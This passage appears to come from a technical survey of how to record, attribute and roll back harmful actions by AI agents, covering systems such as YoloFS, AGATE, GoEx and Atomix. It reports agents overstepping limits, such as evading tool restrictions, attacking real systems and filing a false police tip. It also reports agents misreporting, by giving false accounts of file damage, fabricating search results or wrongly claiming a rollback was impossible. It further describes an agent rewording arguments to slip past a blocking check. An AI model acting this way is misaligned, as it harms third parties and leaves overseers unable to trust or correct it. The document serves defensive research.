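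AgentLoupe slowed three test tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a similar recorder for processes and files, reports slowdowns of 0.2 to 3.5 percent. Both are well below Retro's, but neither tool keeps everything needed to rerun actions. Bao and colleagues start a new identifier at each independent prompt to limit label explosion, but they haven't measured how many false links remain or how many real ones they miss. Their identifier also leads back only to a whole model interaction, so it can't show which email in the context was responsible.

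### YoloFS: recording and holding back file changes

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system specifically for agents. They began with 290 public reports of file misuse by 13 harnesses, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses. Where the reports gave enough detail, the harmful cases looked like this:

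- Overwriting and other bad writes made up 44 percent, deletions 39 percent and leaked secrets 17 percent.
- In 42 percent, the harm reached beyond the project folder.
- The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent, and gave a false account of events in another 11 percent.
- Users noticed at once in 83 percent and later in 10 percent. In the remainder they never noticed.
- In 40 percent, some or all of the loss was permanent.

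A recent copy and a full rollback would have served most of these users well. But people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a wrong number in a price list, so the study probably understates harm that is gradual and hard to notice. An agent also did much of the labelling, and the researchers then reviewed it.

YoloFS stages an agent's changes, holding them back until a person has checked them. The agent's commands run inside a view of the computer's files that looks normal. When a command opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the agent to the copy. A deletion only marks the file as absent in the agent's view. A journal lists each staged file, deletion and rename, with what was there before. The agent can't commit its own changes to the real file system. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them or aborts.

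By default YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the agent sees a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can go back to them. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive locations.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or a clean-up script, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Some of these commands were readable scripts and others were compiled programs. They did not tell the agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it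 accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them.

In the tasks where the agent corrected itself, the damage clearly didn't fit the command. In one, it saw that a program meant to check code style had deleted two files. In the three tasks where it missed the damage, the changes were more plausible. A deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and two commands reset settings files. An agent told to update prices would probably miss a wrong price too, since it would expect the price file to change. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to spot.

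YoloFS was also tested on another 112 routine tasks to see whether it interferes with ordinary work. Each task asked for one file operation, such as copying or deleting, inside or outside the project. The agent succeeded in 99 percent of tasks with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. OpenAI's Codex also needed 0.4 interventions per task and completed every task, so YoloFS requires fewer interventions than some harnesses but not all. Reading and writing large files was about as fast with YoloFS as on an ordinary Linux file system.

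If the pricing agent had used YoloFS, Maria and the 12:00 script would still have read 40 for B until somebody approved the change. But if the reviewer had missed the error, YoloFS's journal would not have been enough for a selective repair. It records file accesses only when YoloFS prompts the user about them or denies them, so it has no full list of what the agent read. It also omits what people and ordinary programs do with the file after a commit, because they work outside YoloFS.

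### Agent-Sentry and AGATE: graphs built to block actions

Agent-Sentry builds a provenance graph that starts from the user's prompt and has a node for each tool call, with its arguments and return value. It links each call to the later calls that used its results, based on the sources the model declares. If an agent reads an invoice and then makes a payment, the graph can show that the account number came from the invoice and not from the user.

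The system compares each proposed action with patterns from earlier runs, then checks sensitive values against a list from legitimate runs. A language model judges the cases that remain unclear. On two existing benchmarks, the version with hand-written checks blocked 94.3 percent of attacks and allowed 95.1 percent of legitimate runs when tested on the same runs it had learned its patterns from. On runs it hadn't seen, it blocked 93.2 percent of attacks and allowed 87.1 percent of legitimate runs.

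*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks what an agent reads and does instead of relying on the model's own account. When an agent reads a file, web page or tool result, AGATE stores the source's location and fingerprints of short stretches of its text. When a later call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE searches the call's arguments for those fingerprints. Separately, it checks whether the operator or a genuine approval from the harness authorised the action, so a claim of approval inside a document has no effect. It records these decisions in an append-only graph of sessions, inputs, actions, effects and files.

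Text matching can miss the influence of untrusted text and can also flag harmless actions. In a simulated mailbox task, AGATE blocked a deletion because its arguments matched untrusted text, but the agent reworded them and got past the check. AGATE also blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file tasks, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read. In a repair, these errors would mean missing some damage and rerunning some steps unnecessarily.

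Zhang and colleagues replayed the stored events from 63 scenarios on two harnesses and got the same graph as the live system every time. Replay rebuilds the record without rerunning any actions, so this shows that the record is consistent but not that it is complete. In scenarios with a known sequence of stages, the recordings contained 89 percent of the expected stages on one harness and 87 percent on the other. In an earlier test on a third harness, the recording missed an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished.

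Both systems need to know only enough to allow or refuse the next action. A repair system would also have to record:

- the full context and model settings for each call, so that it can run the call again;
- the earlier contents of everything the agent changed, so that it can restore them;
- what people and other programs later read and wrote, so that it can follow the damage and keep their work;
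- an identifier from each outside service, such as a payment or message number, so that it can find the effect it has to correct.

It would also have to keep its records for longer. AGATE's store of fingerprints has a fixed size and discards the oldest entries when it fills up. A gate can still work after losing some entries, but a repair that starts months later may need one of them.

### Storage, privacy and tampering

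Saving every context in full wastes space, because the harness resends the earlier messages each round. If a session lasts 100 rounds and each adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the full contexts total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. A harness can instead store each message once, along with any summaries or shortened versions, and list which messages each call used. The stored text is then small compared with Retro's logs, and old versions of large files and databases are likely to take far more space than the text does.

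Privacy is a more serious problem. A complete record includes every customer email, password and private document that reached the model, and AgentLoupe captures this text where it is unencrypted. It also sends the recorded chains to a language model for risk analysis, so one more system has access to them. AGATE masks sensitive fields before storage, which limits what a leak would expose, but a repair can't exactly rerun a model call whose context is partly masked. An owner could instead encrypt the full record and decrypt it only for a repair, though somebody would still have to hold the key.

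The law may eventually require some of these records. The European Union's AI Act includes a logging duty for high-risk systems, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed it for one main group of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mahale observes that nobody has established what an agent's log must contain for an investigator to work out what caused a decision.

As with Retro's logs, the record is useless if the agent can alter it. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, and Zhong and colleagues warn that an agent can delete or overwrite that history. YoloFS keeps its journal outside the view in which the agent's commands run. AGATE stores its logs outside the agent's working folder and relies on the computer's access controls to protect them. That protection remains untested for the real files because the only test used the wrong location. None of the agent-tracing systems that Wang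 and colleagues surveyed reported tamper-evident records, in which any later alteration would show. Even such records would reveal only changes to existing entries. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log may show neither the action nor a gap.

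## Deciding which agent actions to undo

A repair has to start from a root action, which Retro relies on an administrator to identify. After a break-in, the trouble often begins with an unfamiliar login, and the administrator can cancel everything done through it because none of it is worth keeping. But an agent works through its owner's account with permissions the owner gave it, and its harmful actions happen in the same session as work the owner wants. There may be no attacker. Whoever starts the repair then has to judge what the agent should have done, which often depends on what someone meant by a request.

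### Four causes of the same wrong price

A write that sets item B to 4 looks the same in the price file whatever caused it. The supplier's email is one possible cause, and the table lists three others with the root action for each.

| Kind of bad action | How B ends up at 4 | Root action | What the repair puts in its place | Right price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | the supplier's email tells the agent to set it | the reading of the email | the same step without the instruction | 40 |
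| Misread request | the owner asks for 10 percent off, and the agent sets B to 10 percent of 40 | the first model output that contains the misreading | an output that follows the request | 36 |
| Fabricated or mistaken belief | the agent writes in its notes, without any source, that B now costs 4 | the output that first stated the belief | the same notes without the claim | 40 |
| Knowing breach of a restriction | the owner forbids cuts of more than 20 percent without approval, and the agent makes one anyway to match a competitor | the output that chose to pass the limit | a request for approval | 40 until the owner answers |

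The cause can change both the root and the correct result. If the owner wanted 10 percent off, the order should total 10 × 36 + 5 × 13 = 425. Repairing it as if there had been an attack would restore B's price to 40 and send the customer a corrected quote for 465, which is also wrong.

An injected instruction is the easiest of these root causes to handle, because the repair can remove it from the agent's input. If the agent misread a clear request, removing the request would leave the agent with no task, so the repair has to replace something the model produced. If the request was ambiguous, the request is the root cause, and only the person who wrote it can clarify it.

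An agent's mistaken belief can cause problems long after it forms. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Someone reading the end of the log would see an agent stuck in a loop, but the cause was its early decision to rename the account instead of searching the staff directory. Clearing the false belief from the agent's context would end the waiting but leave the account with the wrong name.

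Agents also sometimes breach restrictions knowingly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude models reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. The word "knowingly" needs care, though, because reviewers can't tell from a log how a restriction in the context affected the model's output.

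Some cases fall between a mistaken belief and a knowing breach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Correcting that false statement, the apparent root cause, and running the model again could have repeated the attack. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

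### Three places to start the repair

Even if the supplier's email was the cause, somebody has to choose how far back to start undoing. In the table, the agent edits B and C in its morning session and sends the quote at 12:05 in a separate session.

| | Root: the 09:00 write | Root: the reading of the email | Root: the whole morning session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Price of C | stays at 13 | 13 if the agent makes the edit again without the email, otherwise 12 | 12 |
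| Maria's item D | kept | kept | kept |
| Order total after the script runs again | 465 | 465 or 460 | 460 |
| Any other edit the email caused that morning | stays | removed | removed |
| Legitimate work at risk | none | the edit to C | everything the agent did that morning |

Starting from the write gives the right prices here, but only because the email caused no other damage, which the person choosing the root can't assume. Starting from the session removes all the damage done that morning, but also the change to C that the owner requested. The repair would then send the customer a correction to 460, which would be a second wrong quote. Someone could give the agent the morning's legitimate tasks again, but they would first need a list of them.

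Reading the email is the best of the three roots if the rerun reliably shows whether the agent would still have changed C. None of them covers other sessions in which an agent may have read the same email. To include those, the repair would have to start from the email's arrival in the inbox.

### Undoing too much and undoing too little

A repair can undo legitimate work, such as the edit to C, or leave harm in place, such as a second false price that nobody has noticed. A wider root makes the first error more likely and the second less likely.

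The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an action belongs to the harm, H the cost of leaving it in place if it does, and L the cost of undoing it if it doesn't. On average, undoing the action costs (1 − p) × L and leaving it costs p × H. Undoing is therefore the better choice when

p > L / (L + H)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half. Suppose the agent also changed a supplier's bank details that morning. Leaving a false account number could cost 10,000, while undoing a correct one would cost perhaps 50, because somebody has to enter it again. The threshold is then 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5 percent, so even a small chance that the new number is false justifies undoing the change. The threshold is much higher for a small change to a document's layout that colleagues have spent a week building on. If undoing it would cost 5,000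 and leaving it 100, the threshold is 5,000 / 5,100, or about 98 percent.

A person can also check the action before deciding whether to undo it. With p = 0.3, H = 1,000 and L = 500, the expected loss is 350 from undoing the action and 300 from leaving it. A check that gives the right answer and adds a loss of only 40 is better than either. Checks are most useful when the evidence is unclear and both errors would cause large losses. They waste time when the action is easy to undo and easy to restore.

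The harm from a mistake also varies between actions within a single repair. If the system keeps the version it removes, a person can restore a wrongly undone file edit in a minute, so L is small. A correction sent to a customer whose quote was right is harder to take back. The same level of suspicion can therefore justify restoring the price file at once but holding the email until someone has reviewed it.

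The weak point of this calculation is p, which a repair system could estimate only roughly because the methods for estimating whether an input influenced an output are unreliable. This imprecision matters little for the bank details, where any plausible value of p gives the same decision, but it matters a great deal for ordinary edits.

### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

Evidence about where agents' errors start comes mostly from runs without an attacker. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at general research questions, and 7 from a second collection that includes programming tasks.

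The language model Claude annotated the runs using a written protocol. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields. The most important field was the origin, meaning the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2. No people annotated the same runs under the protocol, so the main check on the origins is a comparison with existing labels.

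In Who&When, human experts marked a "decisive" step in each run, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the step Claude labeled as the origin matched the decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs. It was earlier in 37, typically by 3 steps, and later in 11. The two labels have different definitions, so an earlier origin isn't necessarily a disagreement. When the origin was earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. When the origin was later, the human label mostly pointed to a real error that the agents had since fixed. The two labels were within one step of each other in 66 percent of the short, automatically generated runs, but in only 45 percent of the longer, hand-crafted ones.

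The earlier label is usually the safer root for a repair. Starting from the decisive step would leave the wrong assumption in the agent's plan, just as starting from the 09:00 write leaves the email in its context. But an earlier root makes more work suspect. In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18 percent of the way through, so about four fifths of the steps in a typical run came after it.

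The origins were also varied:

- 42 percent were wrong decisions made with adequate information.
- 26 percent were fabrications, such as reporting the result of a search that the agent never ran.
- 11 percent were observations that an agent misread or dropped.
- The rest were mainly garbled handoffs between agents, faulty tools and defective task descriptions.

In 34 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. A repair that started from a single root would have missed it.

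In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone choosing a root after the fact might start by searching the log for observations that conflict with what an agent later asserted.

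An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response completely removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin of the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other 4, it had spread to state that several agents shared. These numbers are the annotator's judgements from reading logs, and nobody reran the agents to test them. They probably also overstate how often restoration is enough, because no run in the sample changed a shared or outside system. The count therefore includes no sent emails, payments or edits to a colleague's file, which restoring an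 agent's state can't reverse.

### Automated failure attribution

If a model could reliably find the root of a failure, a repair could start without a long human investigation. In this task, which researchers call failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step responsible. The usual target is the decisive error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps meet that definition, the earliest is treated as the decisive error.

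Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs came from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a system called Magentic-One, and human experts settled the labels for the responsible agent and step over several rounds. The original paper tried three approaches: giving a language model the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it to narrow the search. The best results were 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for the exact step. Both figures are dated, because the main experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The step is harder to identify because one agent may act dozens of times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based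 Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a prediction can name the right agent but pick the wrong step, which isn't enough for a repair.

Some of the Who&When labels are doubtful. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned all 184 logs for a crash in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent coordinating the others. It appeared in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. A method can therefore score well by attributing to an agent something the harness did. A repair system also has to consider the harness as a possible root cause.

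Tests from 2026 are larger and have better-grounded labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know where each error is. *BLADE* (2026) removes leftover data from this process that would reveal where the error was inserted. It also reports results for methods that aren't given the task's correct answer, which is closer to the situation of someone starting a repair. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several valid perspectives on what caused a failure, and scores a model's reasons as well as the steps it names.

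Even a high score on these tests would not fully show that a method can choose the right actions to undo. *DeFA* (2026), for example, reports exact accuracy alongside scores that accept a prediction one or three steps away from the actual error. A near miss is useful to a developer who will read the surrounding log. But in the price example, the bad edit to B and the good edit to C are next to each other, so a prediction that is off by one edit could undo the wrong price change. Tests that insert one error per run also leave out failures with several independent causes.

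A bigger limitation is that failure attribution starts from a failed task. If the owner asked the agent to raise C to 13, the agent succeeded, even though it also set B to 4. A test that checks only task completion would count the run as a success, leaving no failure to attribute. Such harm has to be detected another way before anyone can look for its root cause.

### What people want from a repair

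*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which plans people prefer for dealing with harm an agent has caused. It assumes the harm has already been detected.

For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare two pairs of recovery plans each and explain their choices in writing. From the explanations, the researchers drew eight qualities of a plan: how comprehensive, focused, fast, and likely to work it is, how well it prevents a repeat, avoids new harm, and informs those affected, and how far it respects the user's choices. Another 230 people then scored plans on these qualities and picked the better plan in each pair. The paper reports 1,130 of these judgments, while its conference abstract gives 1,150.

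People tended to choose plans that were fast and tightly targeted. With the other scores held equal, one extra point out of five for focus raised the odds that people would choose a plan by about 28 percent, and an extra point for speed raised them by about 29 percent. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by about 27 percent. The other five qualities had no clear overall effect. Preferences varied somewhat with context. Focus mattered more in technically complex situations, such as managing a data centre's energy use, and consulting the user mattered more in mental health support. People disliked comprehensive plans fairly consistently across contexts.

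These people treated undoing too much as a serious error, which favours a narrow root, such as the 09:00 write. But they were reading short descriptions of invented incidents and didn't have to live with whatever a quick plan missed. They also disagreed with one another. On 130 pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of real differences in values, but careless answers or plans of similar quality could also produce a low figure.

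They then used the judgments to train a small model that scores recovery plans. They tested this on BackBench, which has 50 tasks on a Linux desktop. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each incident, the small model picked one, and the agent carried it out. In one task, the agent has posted a file of employee data in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the mistake.

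People compared videos of the recoveries, and a statistical model of their choices estimates that they would prefer the new method to the unaided agent 67 percent of the time. A version in which a general model chose the plan using the list of eight qualities reached 61 percent. The improvement was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps. These percentages reflect people's preferences and don't measure how much harm remained or how much legitimate work survived.

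### A false police tip found in the logs

Everything so far assumes that somebody has noticed the harm. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September.

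In its tip, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The obvious root is the output that invented a witness, but the instructions are another candidate. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. If Anthropic removed the tip and ran the task again with the same instructions, the model could file a similar one.

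The spam filter caught the false tip before anyone acted on it, so the police only had to disregard it. If it had reached a detective, 81 days of interviews and case notes might have depended on it. The tip also got no easier to spot during that time. In the police records, it looked like an ordinary, slightly vague message from the public, and only the agent's log identified its author.

A first search of the logs can also miss harm. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the break-ins described earlier. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others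 as serious. The wider search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts for months. A repair system that deletes its records after a week, as OpenDev does with its snapshots, couldn't have repaired either the January break-in or the July tip.

### Who should decide

Only the user who gave the agent its task can settle what the request meant, because no log can show whether the owner wanted B at 40 or at 36. But the user may not know who else relied on the agent's work, and doesn't bear all the consequences. If the quote for 105 isn't corrected, the customer or a colleague may be harmed. The preference for quick and narrow repairs is another reason not to leave the whole decision to one user.

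An administrator can see how an agent's actions affected other people and compare sessions, for instance to find every agent that read the supplier's email. But administrators usually know less than the user does about what the user intended. They would also need to investigate many small incidents, because agents in a busy office may make thousands of changes a day.

A second model can read all of those logs and may use evidence that the first agent ignored. In the study of 95 runs, an independent judge would have reached 70 failures, more than any other control, compared with 31 for human review. Those figures call for some caution because they are a language model's estimates of how useful another model would be. The false instruction may also steer the second model if it reads the supplier's email while investigating, and the model can be confidently wrong about the exact step.

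Persuasion can't change the rules in a written policy, and people can agree on them before anyone has a stake in a particular incident. The policy can say that a repair never removes a person's edit without asking, or that changes to bank details are reverted on any suspicion. The annotator judged that a clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, would have addressed 64 of the 95 failures. But a policy covers only what its writers thought of. The rules for the Philadelphia test, for example, were reasonably strict but didn't cover forms.

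These strengths suggest dividing the decision. The policy would set how serious each of the two errors is for each type of action and specify who must approve what. A second model that cannot change anything would propose a root and list everything that choosing it would undo. The user would decide what the request meant, and an administrator would approve any repair that affects other people's work or sends something outside the company. The agent that caused the harm should supply evidence but have no say in the decision, because Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

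In the price example, the second model would propose the reading of the email as the root and flag the edit to C as uncertain. The owner could confirm in a few seconds that C was supposed to cost 13, provided they remember the request or the log contains it. That answer is easier to get and more reliable than any estimate of how the email affected the agent.

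## Rolling back an agent's effects on files, databases and outside services

Once somebody has decided which actions to undo, a repair has to remove what those actions did. Retro mostly repairs files on one computer, but agents also change databases and services that other companies run. There are four ways to remove or limit an effect:

- **Restore a saved version.** This is a full rollback of one object, so it also removes every later change to that object.
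- **Run an inverse.** An inverse cancels one action exactly, for example by setting the price of B back to 40. It leaves other changes alone, but it needs the old value.
- **Compensate.** The repair adds a compensating action, such as a refund, when an effect has no exact inverse.
- **Stage the change.** The system holds the change back until a person or a rule approves it, as YoloFS does with files. Cancelling a staged change leaves nothing to clean up, but this works only before release.

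Some effects, such as a leaked password, can't be undone by any of the four. For these, the owner has to rely on damage confinement, which limits in advance what an agent can affect. Confinement failed at PocketOS because the access token was too broad.

### Undo and damage confinement in GoEx

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GoEx, a system that runs actions chosen by a language model on the user's behalf, and introduced undo and damage confinement for those actions. They argue that people usually find it easier to check what an action did than to check its code beforehand, though they accept that other work, such as an audit report, may require checking the process. Checking afterwards is reasonable only if the user can reverse a bad result or has limited the damage in advance.

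For calls to web services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs each action with an undo-action. If an action has no entry, GoEx prompts the model to write one and records whether it worked, so that the model is wrong at most once. Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. Matching actions by name is not always enough. For example, the undo for posting a message in Slack is a call that deletes messages, which may also need to specify how many to delete.

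For databases and files, the user can choose between two methods:

- The model writes an inverse, using the original command and the layout of the database or folder. GoEx tests it in a container, an isolated environment, by running the action and then the inverse and checking whether the starting state returns.
- GoEx keeps versions. For a database, it opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database accepts or cancels together, and leaves it open until the user decides. For files, it saves versions in Git and restricts the agent to one project folder.

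Keeping versions gives a dependable undo. A transaction is more limited because the user can cancel it only before committing, and other users may have to wait while it is open. In the price example, the transaction containing the morning's changes would have had to stay open for five hours.

Model-written inverses avoid the waiting, but Patil and colleagues say they come with "no guarantees". The same model writes the action, its inverse and the test. Because copying a real database takes a lot of resources, the model also makes up a small one for the test. Suppose the action sets B's price to 4. Neither the command nor the database layout contains the old price, so a model that hasn't read it can only guess. If it guesses 45 and puts 45 in the test database, the test passes, and the undo later sets the price to 45 even if the real one was different. GoEx also doesn't trace who used a result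 before the undo, and the paper doesn't report how often undo succeeds.

To confine damage, GoEx simply searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only the matching credentials, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't unlock the user's bank account. A user can also set narrower permissions, such as reading email but not sending it. These limits control which services an agent can reach, but not what it does within its permissions. An agent that emails quotes needs permission to send email, and that permission covers a quote for 105 as well as one for 465.

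### Saving the old value before a change

An inverse is dependable only if the system saves the old value before the change destroys it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build this step into every tool that makes a reversible change. Their system, CoAgent, lets several agents work on the same files or servers at once. Each tool has three phases:

1. **Prepare** saves everything the undo will need. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the tables and their contents.
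2. **Exec** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** is a script that CoAgent can run later to restore the old state.

For the price edit, prepare would save 40, exec would set B to 4, and reverse would set it back to 40.

CoAgent ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If an earlier-ranked agent changes an object after later-ranked agents have, CoAgent uses the reverse scripts to undo the later-ranked agents' changes to that object and makes the earlier-ranked agent's change. It then reapplies the undone changes or lets the agents that made them decide whether to retry.

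It also notifies any later-ranked agent that has already read the old value. In one test, an agent was repairing services that ran the wrong software version while a second agent created a new service by copying one of them. After the notification, the second agent corrected the version and kept the rest of its work. The two agents finished in 32.8 seconds, versus 50.2 seconds when they worked one after the other.

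Lyu and colleagues ran ten workloads of this kind ten times each. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and its results were correct about 5 percent less often. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it was relevant. Agents that ran at the same time without any coordination passed 13 percent of trials.

This is close to selective repair, because only the work that depended on the old value has to change. But CoAgent corrects the order of actions, not their content, so a wrong price wouldn't trigger a correction. It also deletes the saved values when an agent's session commits. If the morning session in the price example had committed before noon, the saved 40 would have been gone before anyone noticed the error.

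CoAgent blocks any change that doesn't go through a registered tool, which rules out free use of the command line. To keep this practical, a separate agent writes new tools on request. Starting with none, it built 25 tools over 71 server-maintenance tasks. Twelve of the tools make changes, and each has a working reverse script. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tool list, which gave agents hints about what to check, so the gain isn't evidence that undo helped.

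*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to databases on other machines by putting a proxy between the agent and the database. The proxy turns each change into three commands that succeed or fail together. The first saves the rows that are about to change, the second makes the change, and the third records which rows it affected. To undo the change, the proxy writes the saved rows back and deletes any rows the agent added. It rejects calls it can't make reversible. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for database commands, so other services would need their own versions.

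The agent's own commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files and running programs Planarian can save. To create a restore point, Planarian pauses the sandbox, saves it and notes the current position in the log of database calls. A rollback undoes the database calls made since that position and restores the sandbox. If Planarian rolled back only the database, a report in the sandbox could describe database changes that no longer exist. The agent keeps its context, and Planarian adds to it a description of the restored state and of what happened in earlier attempts.

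In 50 database tasks, saving after every request and then rolling back added 3 percent to the total time. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests for this test, so it measures this added time but not whether anyone would choose the right point to return to.

### Compensating for completed actions

Many actions have no exact inverse. Cancelling a flight frees the seat, but the airline usually charges a fee. *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* describes Robust Agent Compensation, a system from the software company WSO2 that compensates for such actions automatically. It logs every action as the agent works. If an action fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, the system uses the log to run a compensating action for each completed step, starting with the latest. The compensating actions come from a configuration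 file, the tools' own interface or a language model.

WSO2 tested the system on three new problems that included impossible requests and errors the instructions didn't cover. It handled 8 of 9 runs correctly, compared with 3 of 9 for an ordinary agent. Nine runs are a small sample, and WSO2 designed the problems itself.

A more basic limit is that the system starts compensation only when it detects an error. WSO2 acknowledges that the system can't recognise a wrong answer that raises no error. In the price example, every action succeeded, so the system wouldn't start compensation even though the log would contain the 09:00 edit and the 12:05 email.

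### Holding effects back until they can be final

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines compensation with staging. The system groups related tool calls into a transaction and handles each effect according to its type.

| Type of effect | Example | While the transaction is open | If it commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | a hotel reservation | happens at once | becomes final | Atomix compensates for it |
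| Bufferable | a change to a local file | waits in a staging area | takes effect | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | a confirmation email | waits, and the agent receives a notice that it is queued | goes out | never goes out |

Atomix can commit a transaction only after the software coordinating the agents has closed it to new actions and confirmed that no earlier work on the same objects can still arrive. It aborts the transaction if the agent adds an action after that, or if something the agent read has since changed. For example, if an agent is booking a trip and the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and discards the confirmation email.

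Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 messages addressed to a real mail or web endpoint, all from transactions that would fail. Atomix sent none of them and delivered all 500 valid messages in a matching test. A system that relied only on compensation sent 400 of the invalid messages, and one that restored a checkpoint and retried sent 200. Two other methods also sent none but required more code for each tool.

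The results depend on developers labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the irreversible action, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If an email goes out and a payment then keeps failing, it can only record what happened and report it to the operator.

In a separate test, the researchers made 30 percent of tool calls fail during customer-service tasks. Atomix completed 57 percent of tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying reached 53 percent, which is effectively a tie with only 30 tasks per method. The other methods reached between 0 and 7 percent. With no injected failures, Atomix completed 6 of 10 tasks, so the model's ability also limited the score. None of these tests measures whether Atomix detects a wrong price. That depends on an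 optional check that a developer can add before commit.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, include such a check. Their system, Cordon, treats an agent's whole task as one transaction:

1. It intercepts each tool call before the call takes effect.
2. It applies file changes in a shadow state, a private copy that the agent can read but that nobody else sees.
3. It puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox instead of sending them.
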